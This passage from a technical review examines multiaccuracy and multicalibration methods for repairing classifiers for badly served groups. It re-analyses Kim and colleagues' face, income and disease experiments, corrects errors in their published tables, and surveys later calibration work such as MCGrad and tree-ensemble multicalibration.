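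*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) established how much data the general problem requires, up to logarithmic factors. About d/ε² examples are enough to keep each group's excess error, multiplied by its mass, below ε, where d is the sum of the VC dimensions of the groups and the benchmark models. For most classes, no method can succeed with fewer, even with unlimited computing time. Keeping the excess error itself below ε in a group of mass γ requires replacing ε with γε, which raises the number of examples to about d/(γε)². For an excess error of 0.05 and a mass of 0.1, that is about 40,000 × d examples, ignoring constants.

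Okoroafor's algorithm works without a weight for every pair, but it needs a learning procedure that can search for a group and a model together. Separate good procedures for finding groups and models are not always enough, because combining them can be as hard as a standard problem about dividing networks that computer scientists believe has no fast solution. An ordinary procedure for training models is sufficient if each person belongs to a limited number of groups that a program can list, such as all combinations of a few recorded traits. The number of examples needed then grows with 1/γ instead of 1/γ².

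## The original experiments on faces, income and disease

The audit sets that Kim and colleagues used were too small for their theorems to guarantee much, so the case for the method rests largely on their experiments. They ran one on photographs of faces, one on census records and one on health records with artificial disease labels. The face experiment used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB) from *Gender Shades* and LFW+a, a version of Labeled Faces in the Wild with labels for gender and race.

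| | PPB | LFW+a | Income | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data of the initial model | CelebA, over 200,000 photographs | CelebA | 27,145 adults | 32,000 people |
| Audit set | 855 | 6,263 | 3,017 | 4,000 |
| Test set | 415 | 6,880 | 15,060 | 4,000 (by subtraction) |
| Auditor | Ridge regression | Ridge regression | Regression tree | Regression tree |
| Rounds | 5 | 7 | 50 | Not reported |

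For income and disease, the training, audit and test data all came from the same population. The face classifier was trained on CelebA and then applied to different kinds of photographs. It correctly classified 98.4% of CelebA's test images, 94.6% of LFW+a and 90.1% of the PPB portraits. Some of the errors that boosting repaired may therefore have come from the change of dataset rather than from the model serving a group badly. Kim and colleagues suggest that the method could be a lightweight alternative to transfer learning, which adapts a trained model to new data.

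### The parliamentary portraits

The published PPB percentages correspond to whole numbers of people, which show how small the test was.

| Mistakes on PPB | Darker women (88) | Darker men (104) | Lighter women (96) | Lighter men (127) | Everyone (415) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 35 (39.8%) | 1 (1.0%) | 5 (5.2%) | 0 | 41 (9.9%) |
| Multiaccuracy Boost | 11 (12.5%) | 3 (2.9%) | 1 (1.0%) | 1 (0.8%) | 16 (3.9%) |
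| Last layer retrained | 12 (13.6%) | 3 (2.9%) | 2 (2.1%) | 1 (0.8%) | 18 (4.3%) |
| Separate last layers | 10 (11.4%) | 4 (3.8%) | 3 (3.1%) | 0 | 17 (4.1%) |
| Last two layers retrained | 6 (6.8%) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 (2.2%) |

The last three rows show comparison methods that need access to the classifier's weights. Two of them retrain the end of the network on the whole audit set. The "separate last layers" method trains one last layer for each group, presumably the two skin types here, so it also needs group labels. For the method that retrains two layers, the numbers for darker men and lighter women follow from the published error rates for all women (3.8%) and all men (0.9%).

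The improvement for darker-skinned women is real. Even if boosting had corrected all 35 of the original mistakes and made 11 new ones, the net gain of 24 would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero. But the remaining error rate is uncertain. With 11 mistakes among 88 women, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 21%.

The test is also too small to rank the methods for darker-skinned women. Retraining two layers misclassified five fewer of them than boosting did. If the methods were equally good and disagreed about only five women, one method would be right about all five about 6% of the time by chance. The small sample also limits what the test can show about harm. The number of men misclassified rose from one to four, which could be chance or a sign of a problem that a larger test would expose.

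Kim and colleagues describe PPB as a "stress test" because the audit set is so small, but the test is less severe than it sounds because the benchmark is balanced. About 180 of the 855 audit portraits show darker-skinned women, while the LFW+a audit set contained only about 130 Black women among 6,263 people, if it had the same mix as its test set.

### A wrong total in the LFW+a results

| Test error on LFW+a (%) | Share of test set | Initial model | Multiaccuracy Boost | Separate last layers | Last layer retrained |
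|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 5.4 | 4.1 as printed | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Women | 21.0 | 23.1 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| Men | 79.0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Black | 4.9 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| Non-Black | 95.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Black women | 2.1 | 20.4 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 8.8 |
| Black men | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Non-Black women | 18.8 | 23.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Non-Black men | 76.3 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

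The preprint swaps the shares of Black men and non-Black women. Black men cannot be 18.8% of the test set if all Black people together are 4.9%. The table above corrects this.

The more important mistake is in the overall error after boosting. Weighting the published errors for women and men by their shares gives

0.210 × 11.3% + 0.790 × 3.2% = 4.9%,

not 4.1%. The division by race gives 4.95% and the division into four groups 4.93%. The same calculation reproduces the printed totals for the initial model and the two alternatives, so the likeliest explanation is a misprint or a figure left over from another run.

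The correction raises boosting's overall error from 4.1%, which would be the lowest in the table, to 4.9%, which is higher than either alternative's. The correction also removes the autoencoder's overall lead in the comparison of image representations. The published group errors imply 4.9% for the autoencoder, 4.9% for the classifier's last layer and 4.5% for its second-to-last layer.

Counted in people, the overall error fell by about 35 mistakes out of 370, while the printed total implies a fall of about 90. The 35 comes from the earlier figures of 171 fewer mistakes on women and 136 more on men. At least 307 decisions must have changed from right to wrong or the reverse, so the standard error of the net change is at least about 17. The overall gain is therefore at most about two standard errors. The gain for women and the loss for men are both far clearer.

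The percentages for Black women are consistent with a drop from 30 mistakes to 12 among 147 people. Mistakes on Black men rose from 4 to 8 among about 187 people.

### Boosting against retraining

In the conference version, Kim and colleagues say that boosting performs "comparably and sometimes even better than very strong white-box alternatives", meaning methods with full access to the model. The only such method in that version retrains the last two layers on PPB, and it has a lower error than boosting in every group they list. They chose to retrain two layers because that worked best among the retraining methods they tried. In an earlier comparison on the same portraits, where they retrained only the last layer, boosting misclassified two fewer people.

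The LFW+a results, which the conference version omits, give more support to the claim that boosting is sometimes better. On LFW+a, boosting had an error of 8.2% for Black women, compared with 11.6% for retraining in the August 2018 preprint and 8.8% for the last-layer version in the table. These differences amount to five people and one person, respectively. Retraining was better overall on both collections, once the LFW+a total is corrected and the PPB comparison uses two retrained layers.

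Boosting can still be useful to a customer who can't retrain the model because they can't see its weights. But an owner who can do either has little reason, based on these results, to choose boosting over retraining with an audit set of this size.

Kim and colleagues also varied the size of the audit set in the preprint, and boosting gained on retraining as the set shrank. This is plausible because retraining two layers of a network adjusts many weights at once, which is risky with few examples. The result matters most for the repairer they had in mind, who has little labelled data. They report the direction of the effect but no numbers, so it is hard to say at what point a repairer should switch to boosting. On PPB, retraining was still ahead with 855 portraits. Later work on last-layer retraining is also relevant to this choice.

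For faces, Kim and colleagues also did not report how well a simple gender classifier would do alone if fitted to the autoencoder's numbers for the 855 labelled portraits. A customer with those portraits and an autoencoder could use such a classifier instead of the purchased one. The face auditor's target partly follows the true label, so some of the improvement might come from learning gender afresh.

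### Income

The income experiment used Adult, a standard data set from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Kim and colleagues removed the columns for race and sex before training the initial model, a neural network with two hidden layers, and gave the auditor the same reduced set of features.

| Test error on Adult (%) | Share of test set | Initial model | Multiaccuracy Boost | Separate networks |
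|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 19.7 |
| Women | 32.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| Men | 67.7 | 24.2 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Black | 9.7 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| White | 90.3 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Black women | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Black men | 4.9 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 15.3 |
| White women | 27.4 | 9.8 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| White men | 62.9 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 25.3 |

The preprint swaps the population shares of Black and white people, which Kim and colleagues corrected in the conference version. They left a smaller mistake, giving the separate networks' error for white people as 19.9%. It should be about 20.7%, because it must be the average of the errors for white women and white men, weighted by their numbers.

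Boosting lowered the error in every group, and the overall fall of 4.6 percentage points on 15,060 test records is well beyond chance. But most of the benefit went to white men rather than to neglected minorities. White men were the largest group and had the highest initial error, and they accounted for about nine in ten of the roughly 690 mistakes that boosting removed. For Black women, the error fell from 4.8% to 4.5%, or two or three fewer mistakes among about 720 people.

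Even without the gender column, the auditor's remaining features would also have revealed the sex of many married people. Kim and colleagues mention removing only race and gender. University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, a copy of the data's original documentation, lists another column for a person's relationship to the household, with "husband" and "wife" among its values.

The same documentation shows how weak the initial model was. Predicting a low income for everyone is wrong about 24.8% of the time. In 1996, 1R, which bases its rule on a single feature, had an error of 19.5%, almost the same as the neural network's 19.3%. The decision-tree program C4.5 had an error of 15.5% with default settings, and the best method listed had 14.05%. Those methods could use race and sex, which may have helped them slightly. Even so, 50 rounds of boosting only reduced the network's error to about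 what several ordinary methods had achieved more than twenty years earlier.

The separate networks are a poor benchmark because Kim and colleagues trained one for each combination of race and sex using only the 3,017 audit records. That leaves about 145 records for Black women and a similar number for Black men, whereas the boosted model also draws on the 27,145 records used to train the initial model. The comparison supports their point that a small audit set is a bad basis for a new model in each group, but it doesn't test how well group models would do if trained on all the available data.

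The four networks had an overall error only 0.4 points higher than the initial model, which was trained on nine times as many records. The initial model therefore probably did not learn all it could from the extra data.

### Disease

For the disease experiment, Kim and colleagues took 40,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health database, with 60 features for each person. They divided the people by sex and age and invented a different rule for the disease in each of the four groups. Each rule was a polynomial in the features, of order 1 (a weighted sum) for old women, 2 for young women, 4 for old men and 6 for young men. Neither the initial model nor the auditor received age or sex.

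The experiment's results differ greatly between one version of the preprint and the conference version, and the initial model is much worse in that version of the preprint.

| Test error on disease (%) | All | Old women | Old men | Young women | Young men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 100 | 15.0 | 19.7 | 24.6 | 40.7 |
| *Conference version* | | | | | |
| Initial model | 18.9 | 36.8 | 10.9 | 24.9 | 12.8 |
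| Multiaccuracy Boost | 16.0 | 26.5 | 9.0 | 22.7 | 11.6 |
| Separate networks | 19.5 | 37.6 | 10.3 | 29.3 | 11.3 |
| *Other preprint version* | | | | | |
| Initial model | 36.5 | 36.4 | 31 | 48 | 32.5 |
| Multiaccuracy Boost | 21.6 | 13.5 | 6.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| Separate networks | 26.5 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 37.5 | 27.7 |

In the conference version, boosting helped old women most. They make up 15% of the population but account for about half of the overall improvement. This is the clearest case in the tabular experiments of the auditor finding a small, badly served group without its label. Separate networks did slightly better for young men, the largest group.

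The overall gain from boosting is 14.9 points in one version and 2.9 in the other. Only the conference version mentions searching for the best training settings for the initial model, and better training would leave less for boosting to repair. However, the separate networks' error for old women also changed, from 26.2% to 37.6%, so the invented labels were probably different too, and the tuning may explain only part of the difference in gains.

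The benchmark is suspect in this experiment too. The rule for old women is the simplest of the four, and the audit set should contain about 600 old women. If their labels follow a weighted sum of 60 features without much noise, even logistic regression should be wrong far less often than 37.6% of the time. Either the labels were noisy or the separate network was badly trained. The tables also omit the share of positive labels in each group, so readers cannot compare any of these errors with the error from always guessing the more common label.

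The disease labels are artificial, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can work when groups follow different rules. It is not evidence that real diseases have such patterns.

### Repairing groups or finishing the training?

Since Multiaccuracy Boost is a form of gradient boosting, the natural control is to run the same 50 rounds on the same 3,017 income records, starting from a constant instead of the initial model. If the error were again about 14.7%, the initial network would have contributed nothing, whereas a clearly higher error would mean that what the network had learned was worth keeping. Kim and colleagues did not report this run for income or disease, so we can't tell from their results whether the method repaired the model for badly served groups or simply replaced a poorly trained model.

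Kim and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that "suboptimal training" of their initial models may explain some of the gains, though they believe it is not the only factor. Boosting still improved the tuned disease model, which gives their view some support. The face classifier is also hard to call undertrained, given its 98.4% accuracy on photographs like those it was trained on. The undertraining objection is strongest for the income model.

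Later work suggests that the missing control would have been a serious competitor. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) trained more than 340,000 model configurations on eight tabular data sets, including Adult. They compared gradient-boosted trees and random forests with methods designed to protect groups, and measured accuracy in four groups on each data set. The tree models matched or beat the specialised methods on worst-group accuracy, apart from two cases where the difference was within sampling error, although nothing in the trees' training referred to groups. Gardner and colleagues did not test Multiaccuracy Boost, and their trees had far more training data than a repairer's audit set would provide. Still, anyone who wants good predictions for every group in income data would do well to try ordinary boosted trees before repairing a neural network.

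Experiments with multiaccuracy post-processing on newer census data support the same conclusion. In *Multigroup Robustness* (2024), post-processing did not change a decision tree of unlimited depth on tasks about income, public health insurance and employment. It changed XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, only a little. These models had group membership among their features, so they could give each group its own predictions. Kim and colleagues' network lacked those features, and post-processing may help more when the data doesn't include them.

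A fair comparison also has to give the extra labels to both the repaired model and the unrepaired one. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) did this for a related kind of repair in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*. They trained the unrepaired models on the examples that the repair would otherwise have used, in addition to the usual training data. On tabular data, repair then failed to improve the worst group's calibration error for simple neural networks. Kim and colleagues did not retrain their income network on all 30,162 records. Adding the audit set would have increased its training data by only 11%, so the extra records alone probably explain little of the improvement. Better training on its existing records could explain much more.

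### Replication

No one appears to have independently replicated the original face, income or disease results. Others, including Long and colleagues in their kernel comparison, have since run multiaccuracy algorithms on census data, but with different initial models and measures of success.

Kim and colleagues released code with instructions only for LFW+a, the collection they left out of the conference version. Rerunning that experiment could settle whether the overall error is 4.1% or 4.9%. The income experiment would be easy to repeat with the missing control, since the data is public and the published test set has the standard 15,060 records. The disease experiment would be harder to reproduce exactly, because the published description gives the orders of the polynomials but not their coefficients.

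## Calibration within groups: a stronger condition and whether it pays

Multiaccuracy limits only average residuals, so a model can satisfy it even if its scores carry no information about anyone's label. Two stronger conditions also require calibration, meaning that about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 should have label 1. Calibrated multiaccuracy requires this over the whole population and is only a little harder to achieve than multiaccuracy, while multicalibration requires it within every group and is much harder to achieve. Most experiments with multicalibration have measured calibration or loss rather than the group errors that Kim and colleagues wanted to repair.

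### Definitions

A model is *calibrated* if, for every score v that it gives, a share v of the people with that score have label 1. Its *calibration error* is the average gap between the two,

E[|E[y | f(x)] − f(x)|],

where E[y | f(x)] is the share of label 1 among people with the same score as x. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A model that gives everyone the population's average is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything.

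*Calibrated multiaccuracy* with tolerance α requires a model to be multiaccurate for the class C and to have a calibration error of at most α over the whole population. The 2022 paper *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* introduced this combination.

*Multicalibration* is the condition that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed alongside multiaccuracy. In the form used by Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, every c in C must satisfy

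Σ P(f(x) = v) × |E[c(x) · (f(x) − y(x)) | f(x) = v]| ≤ α,

where the sum runs over all the scores v that the model gives, and P(f(x) = v) is the share of people with score v. The vertical bars are inside the sum, so a group's scores can't be too high at one value and too low at another without failing the test. If c is 1 for everyone, the sum is the calibration error. Without the bars, it is the ordinary test value from multiaccuracy. A multicalibrated model therefore satisfies both of the weaker conditions, provided that C contains the constant test.

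An example with two equally large groups separates the conditions.

| Group | Score | Share of population | Share with label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 25% | 50% |
| A | 0.7 | 25% | 50% |
| B | 0.3 | 25% | 10% |
| B | 0.7 | 25% | 90% |

Of all the people with a score of 0.3, 30% have label 1, and of those with 0.7, 70% do. The average score in each group is also right, so the model satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy with a tolerance of zero. But every score in group A is 0.2 too high or too low, and the sum in the definition of multicalibration is 0.1 for that group.

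A multicalibrated model would give everyone in A a score of 0.5 and the members of B scores of 0.1 and 0.9. A lender who sets interest rates by the score would gain from the change, but one who only accepts or refuses at the cut-off of 1/2 would gain nothing, because half the decisions in A and a tenth of those in B would still be wrong. Better calibration inside a group lowers the group's error only where it moves scores across the cut-off.

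### What plain multiaccuracy misses

The earlier example with four equally common types of people shows what calibration adds. The model passed the tests for c and for the whole population but classified only 50% of people correctly, compared with 75% for c itself. Alternating between recalibration and corrections along c can improve the model, but rescaling its scores alone can't.

| | Label | c | Initial score | Recalibrated | Corrected along c | Recalibrated again |
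|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Type II | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Type III | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Type IV | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Test value of c | | | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration error | | | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | | | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Right decisions | | | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

Recalibration replaces each score with the share of label 1 among the people with that score, which is 1/2 for both scores. The test c, which the initial model passed, now has a value of 1/4. Subtracting 1/4 × c(x) from each score fixes this but breaks the calibration, which a second recalibration restores. The final model passes both tests, is calibrated, and makes the same decisions as c.

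This alternation always ends. If a test has value v, subtracting v × c(x) from the scores lowers the mean squared error by at least v². Recalibration lowers it by at least the square of the calibration error. The mean squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there are fewer than 1/α² steps that each repair a violation larger than α.

Casacuberta and colleagues built their version of the failure from coin tosses. The label is the majority of three coins, and the tests can use any information except the third coin. The model also takes a majority but reverses the third coin, so it is right when the first two coins agree and wrong when they differ, because the third coin then decides the label. A real model could fail similarly if it used a feature backwards and the auditor did not have that feature. A calibration check would still reveal the problem, because only half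 of the people with a score of 1 would have label 1.

### How far the split replaces calibration

Multiaccuracy Boost would also detect the model's errors in the four-type example, because it audits the people above and below the initial model's cut-off separately. Types I and IV, with initial scores of 1, form the set X₁. Half of them have label 0, so the constant test equals 1/4 on X₁. On X₀, which contains types II and III, it equals −1/4.

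If the client first replaces the scores of exactly 0 and 1 with less extreme ones, the algorithm can move them. In X₀, c distinguishes the two types, so their scores approach the true labels. In X₁, c is the same for both types, so both scores approach 1/2. The repaired model classifies 75% of people correctly, the same share as c.

The split therefore works as a calibration check with two wide bins, but it misses errors inside a bin. Suppose f₀ scores half of X₁ at 0.6 and the other half at 0.9, while the true shares with label 1 are 0.9 and 0.6 respectively. The average residual in X₁ is zero, and correcting the scores would not change any decision at the cut-off of 1/2. But a lender who charged more for lower scores would charge the wrong half more.

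The bins also come from f₀, not the repaired model. If f₀ gave everyone a score of 0.4, X₁ would be empty, and the split would add nothing to the ordinary tests. A repaired model could then pass the final audit with scores no better than chance. Recalibrating after the last correction and auditing again can fix this.

### What overall calibration guarantees

Suppose the best test in C has correlation ρ with the labels, so it is right for a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of people. With a tolerance of α, multiaccuracy's guarantee falls from 2ρ − 1 to 2ρ − 1 − 2α. Casacuberta and colleagues proved that if the model is also calibrated to within α, its rounded decisions have correlation at least ρ − 4α with the labels.

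The first bound allows twice the error of c because c can disagree with the true labels and with the model's labels on different people. If c is wrong about 10% of people, then by multiaccuracy it also disagrees for about 10% with labels drawn at random from the model's scores. If these two groups don't overlap, the drawn labels are wrong for about 20% of people. Rounding the scores can double the error again, which explains the factor of four in the earlier comparison with multi-group learning.

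Calibration removes both factors.

1. If the model gave everyone a score of 1/2, the test value of c would have a size of ρ/2. Multiaccuracy allows at most α. The scores must therefore differ from 1/2 by at least ρ/2 − α on average.
2. In a calibrated model, the decision for a person with a score of 0.8 or 0.2 is right with probability 0.8. In general, the probability is 1/2 plus the score's distance from 1/2. A calibration error of α lowers the average accuracy by at most α.
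3. The share of right decisions is therefore at least 1/2 + ρ/2 − 2α, which is the accuracy of c minus 2α.

If the best test classifies 80% of people correctly and α is 0.01, calibrated multiaccuracy guarantees that at least 78% of decisions are correct. Multiaccuracy alone guarantees 59%, and only when labels are drawn at random according to the scores.

Step 2 only needs the scores to be right on average among the people scored above 1/2, and separately among those below, which is weaker than full calibration. The split checks this for the initial model, f₀. If f₀ passes the first audit in both halves and over everyone, it is nearly as accurate as the best test in the class. Once corrections have moved people across 1/2, the halves no longer match the decisions and the argument fails.

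The guarantee covers the whole population. The same three steps work inside a group only if the model is calibrated there, which is why someone concerned with group error might want multicalibration. If C contains a group of mass γ and also the test c restricted to it, a multicalibrated model's error in the group is at most the error of c there plus 2α/γ. For multiaccuracy, the bound was four times the error of c plus 2α/γ. In the example with groups A and B, multicalibration brought no such gain, because no test based on group membership was right about more than half of A.

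Multicalibration also helps when several people use the same scores for different purposes. For any loss in a broad family, a simple transformation of the scores does about as well as the best function in C. Calibrated multiaccuracy guarantees this for a narrower family of losses.

### What each condition costs

Algorithms for all three conditions can use the same auditor, a weak agnostic learner, but they need to call it different numbers of times. In the table, β is the size of the correlation that the learner is guaranteed to find when some test exceeds the tolerance α. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and its numbers of examples are for the best known methods, not for Multiaccuracy Boost.

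| | Multiaccuracy | Calibrated multiaccuracy | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the auditor grow in proportion to | 1/β² | 1/β² | 1/(α²β⁴) |
| Calls at α = β = 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Labelled examples grow in proportion to | 1/α² | 1/α^2.5 | 1/α³ |
| Examples at α = 0.1 | 100 | about 320 | 1,000 |

Multicalibration needs a lot of data because it has to hold even for scores that few people receive. In the face experiment's audit set, a group that makes up 5% of the set has about 43 members. Dividing them into ten score ranges leaves about four people per range, too few for a reliable estimate. Adding overall calibration takes much less data, since it only requires fitting one function of one variable to the whole audit set.

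Casacuberta and colleagues call calibrated multiaccuracy the "Goldilocks zone" and note that standard regression and calibration software is enough to achieve it. Their recommendation seems right for someone who has a few thousand examples to repair a model with, because recalibration adds little work and rules out the worst failure that multiaccuracy permits.

### The 2024 experiments

In 2024, Hansen and colleagues tested whether existing multicalibration algorithms were worth using. They ran two of them more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models trained on five tabular data sets, and another 1,700 times on models for images and text. Each data set had between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, and every group made up more than 0.5% of the data. They mainly measured the worst group's calibration error, smoothed to avoid choosing bins. The only other measure they used was overall accuracy, so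 the results do not cover group error.

On tabular data, the algorithms did little for random forests and logistic regression, which were already well calibrated, just as they did little for the simple neural networks mentioned earlier. The exception was a data set on mortgage applications, where the worst group's calibration error fell by 0.03 to 0.07. Naive Bayes classifiers, support vector machines and single decision trees were badly calibrated at the start, and their worst-group error almost always fell by 0.05 or more. Isotonic regression often did about as well for these models. It fits a single non-decreasing function from old scores to new ones and uses no information about groups.

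The results on MEPS, a survey of medical spending, show why calibration error should be reported with accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm appeared to improve the naive Bayes classifier, lowering its worst-group calibration error from 0.287 to 0.104 and raising its accuracy from 71.4% to 83.5%. But the algorithm ended with identical figures for all six kinds of initial model, including a neural network that had started with better ones, 0.086 and 86.4%. The settings Hansen and colleagues selected probably reserved all the training data for the repair, so the initial model contributed nothing. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of positive labels in MEPS as 16.9%, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right 83.1% of the time, almost as often as the repaired model.

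The algorithms did better on images and text, where the data sets were larger. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm lowered the worst group's calibration error in five of six experiments, and isotonic regression did so in four. The table shows two of the text experiments. One trained an image-style network (ResNet-56) on Amazon reviews, and the other used a small language model (DistilBERT) to detect toxic comments.

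| | Reviews: worst-group calibration error | Reviews: accuracy | Comments: worst-group calibration error | Comments: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.094 | 86.7% | 0.060 | 91.5% |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | 0.047 | 84.8% | 0.043 | 91.5% |
| Newer multicalibration algorithm | 0.081 | 86.3% | 0.043 | 91.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.078 | 86.3% | 0.032 | 91.6% |

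On the reviews, halving the calibration error led to 19 more mistakes per 1,000. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the scores are used. On the comments, the method that ignored groups had the lowest error. This can happen when a model is overconfident about everyone, because a single rescaling then corrects every group.

Part of the loss in accuracy comes from setting data aside. On the mortgage data, a neural network reached its lowest worst-group calibration error with 40% of the training examples reserved for the repair, but its highest accuracy with 10% reserved. The difference in accuracy was about two percentage points. Reusing the training data for the repair avoided this loss but usually did not improve calibration, and on some data sets it made calibration much worse. Kim and colleagues' repairer faces a different choice, because someone else has already trained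 the model and the audit set is extra data.

The algorithms were also hard to tune. Many settings did not improve the worst group's calibration, and the best settings differed between data sets. Hansen and colleagues therefore advised practitioners to try isotonic regression or a similar method before multicalibration.

### Putting the score among the features

Those algorithms sort the scores into bins and repair each bin separately, which leaves few examples in each and makes the result sensitive to the choice of bins. Since 2025, several research groups have replaced them with algorithms that need no bins during training. These use boosted trees and add the model's current score to the trees' input features.

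This small change connects them closely to Multiaccuracy Boost. A regression tree given only a person's features can detect that the model scores people over 60 too low on average. A tree that is also given the score can detect that the underestimate is confined to those with scores between 0.6 and 0.7. If no such tree can detect a pattern in the residuals, the model is approximately multicalibrated. Kim and colleagues' split is a limited version of the same idea, with a single fixed threshold on the initial score.

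MCGrad, an algorithm that Tax and colleagues developed at Meta, works on the log-odds scale, like Multiaccuracy Boost. Each round trains a full set of boosted trees on the features and the current score, adds their output to the log-odds, and multiplies the sum by a constant close to 1. The new scores then pass the tests built from the features and the old scores but may still fail tests built from the new scores, so another round follows. The algorithm stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls, and if the first round brings no improvement, it returns the initial model. The user lists the features that matter, such as age and country, but doesn't have to define groups.

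Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with three other methods on 11 public data sets, starting from logistic regression. They measured multicalibration by the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group. Over a very large collection of automatically generated groups, MCGrad lowered this measure by an average of 56%, compared with 12% for the next best method. That comparison favours MCGrad, because the next best method had been given only a short list of groups. On the listed groups, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad and 51% for the other method.

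MCGrad also lowered the average log loss by 10%. Some of this gain may have little to do with groups, because boosted trees often predict tabular data better than logistic regression does, and a repair made of boosted trees can capture patterns the initial model missed. The same doubt applies to Kim and colleagues' income experiment, and both experiments lack a comparison with boosted trees trained without the initial model.

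The results from Meta's systems partly answer this doubt, because the first 27 models tested there were already boosted trees. Tax and colleagues compared each model live with MCGrad and with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. MCGrad was significantly better for 24 of the 27, and Meta deployed those versions. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones, improved for 24 models and did not change for the other three. In the largest of the four published examples, it rose from 0.53 to 0.66.

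Platt scaling does not change the order of the scores, so it can't change this area. The comparison therefore shows that more boosting improved the ranking, not that calibration within groups did.

On a second platform, Tax and colleagues evaluated 120 models with and without MCGrad. Overall calibration error improved for 86% of them and log loss for 89%. The median reduction was 54% for calibration error but only 1.4% for log loss. In a later round with 65 models, calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues investigated some of the first-round failures and traced most of them to mistakes in how people had specified the training and test data, such as drawing them from different populations. These figures measure calibration, loss and ranking over whole populations, so they do not establish whether any badly served group received fewer wrong decisions.

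MCGrad is also fast enough for such systems. With 1,000 groups, it added about 20 microseconds to a prediction, while Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm added about 5,000.

### How much more multicalibration achieves than multiaccuracy

Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) compare the two conditions most directly in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*. Their method adds many small trees to a finished model, each with two questions, typically one about the model's score and one about group membership. It fits all the trees in a single run by minimising squared error. They measured the worst group's calibration error for this method and for a multiaccurate model built with one linear correction for the groups.

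| Worst-group calibration error | Initial model | Multiaccurate model | Jin and colleagues' method | Share of the improvement that multiaccuracy achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.282 | 0.094 | 0.087 | 97% |
| Income as a number | 0.155 | 0.057 | 0.044 | 89% |
| Travel time to work | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 92% |
| Age from a photograph | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.021 | 70% |
| Type of skin lesion | 0.291 | 0.169 | 0.089 | 60% |
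| Toxic comments | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.025 | 51% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. On the three census tasks, multiaccuracy achieved about nine tenths or more of the stronger condition's improvement, and on the yes-or-no income task the remaining difference is well within the variation between runs. On images and text, the stronger condition improved the models clearly more than multiaccuracy did. This is consistent with what Hansen and colleagues found, although Jin and colleagues started from worse models on the census data, where they used linear ones.

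The multiaccurate model also had a lower worst-group error than both older multicalibration algorithms on two of the three census tasks, regardless of how many bins they used. With limited data, achieving multiaccuracy can be more useful than only coming close to multicalibration, even though multicalibration is the stronger condition.

Jin and colleagues proved that if a second run of their method would lower the squared error by at most ε, the model from the first run has a multicalibration error of at most √ε, apart from the effect of rounding the scores. For all six tasks, they tested the assumption that a second run would hardly lower the error. On the yes-or-no income task, the first run lowered the squared error from 0.1831 to 0.1432, and a second run lowered it only to 0.1431, which would make the bound about 0.01. The check can't rule out that a better fitting procedure would have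 found a larger improvement, and Jin and colleagues give artificial examples where the assumption fails.

### Does repeated boosting converge?

In MCGrad, unlike in ordinary boosting, each round's scores become features in the next round, so the tests change along with the model. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, proved that the process still converges. After each round, the model passes the tests that use the previous scores. If the new scores are almost the same, it must also nearly pass the tests that use the new scores. So it is enough to show that the changes shrink, and they do, because every substantial change lowers the training loss, which can't fall below zero.

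If each round fits its trees nearly optimally, the multicalibration error on the training data in the best of T rounds is at most a constant times 1/√T, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

The guarantee for new people is much weaker. With n examples and p possible tests, the bound on the error shrinks as (p/n)^(1/6) if the number of rounds grows in proportion to (n/p)^(1/3). Halving the bound then requires 64 times as much data and four times as many rounds. The proof also assumes tests that change smoothly with the score, but an ordinary tree's output jumps at each threshold. In practice, Haimovich and colleagues recommend stopping when performance on held-out data stops improving, as MCGrad does. Their results concern multicalibration error, not the number of wrong decisions.

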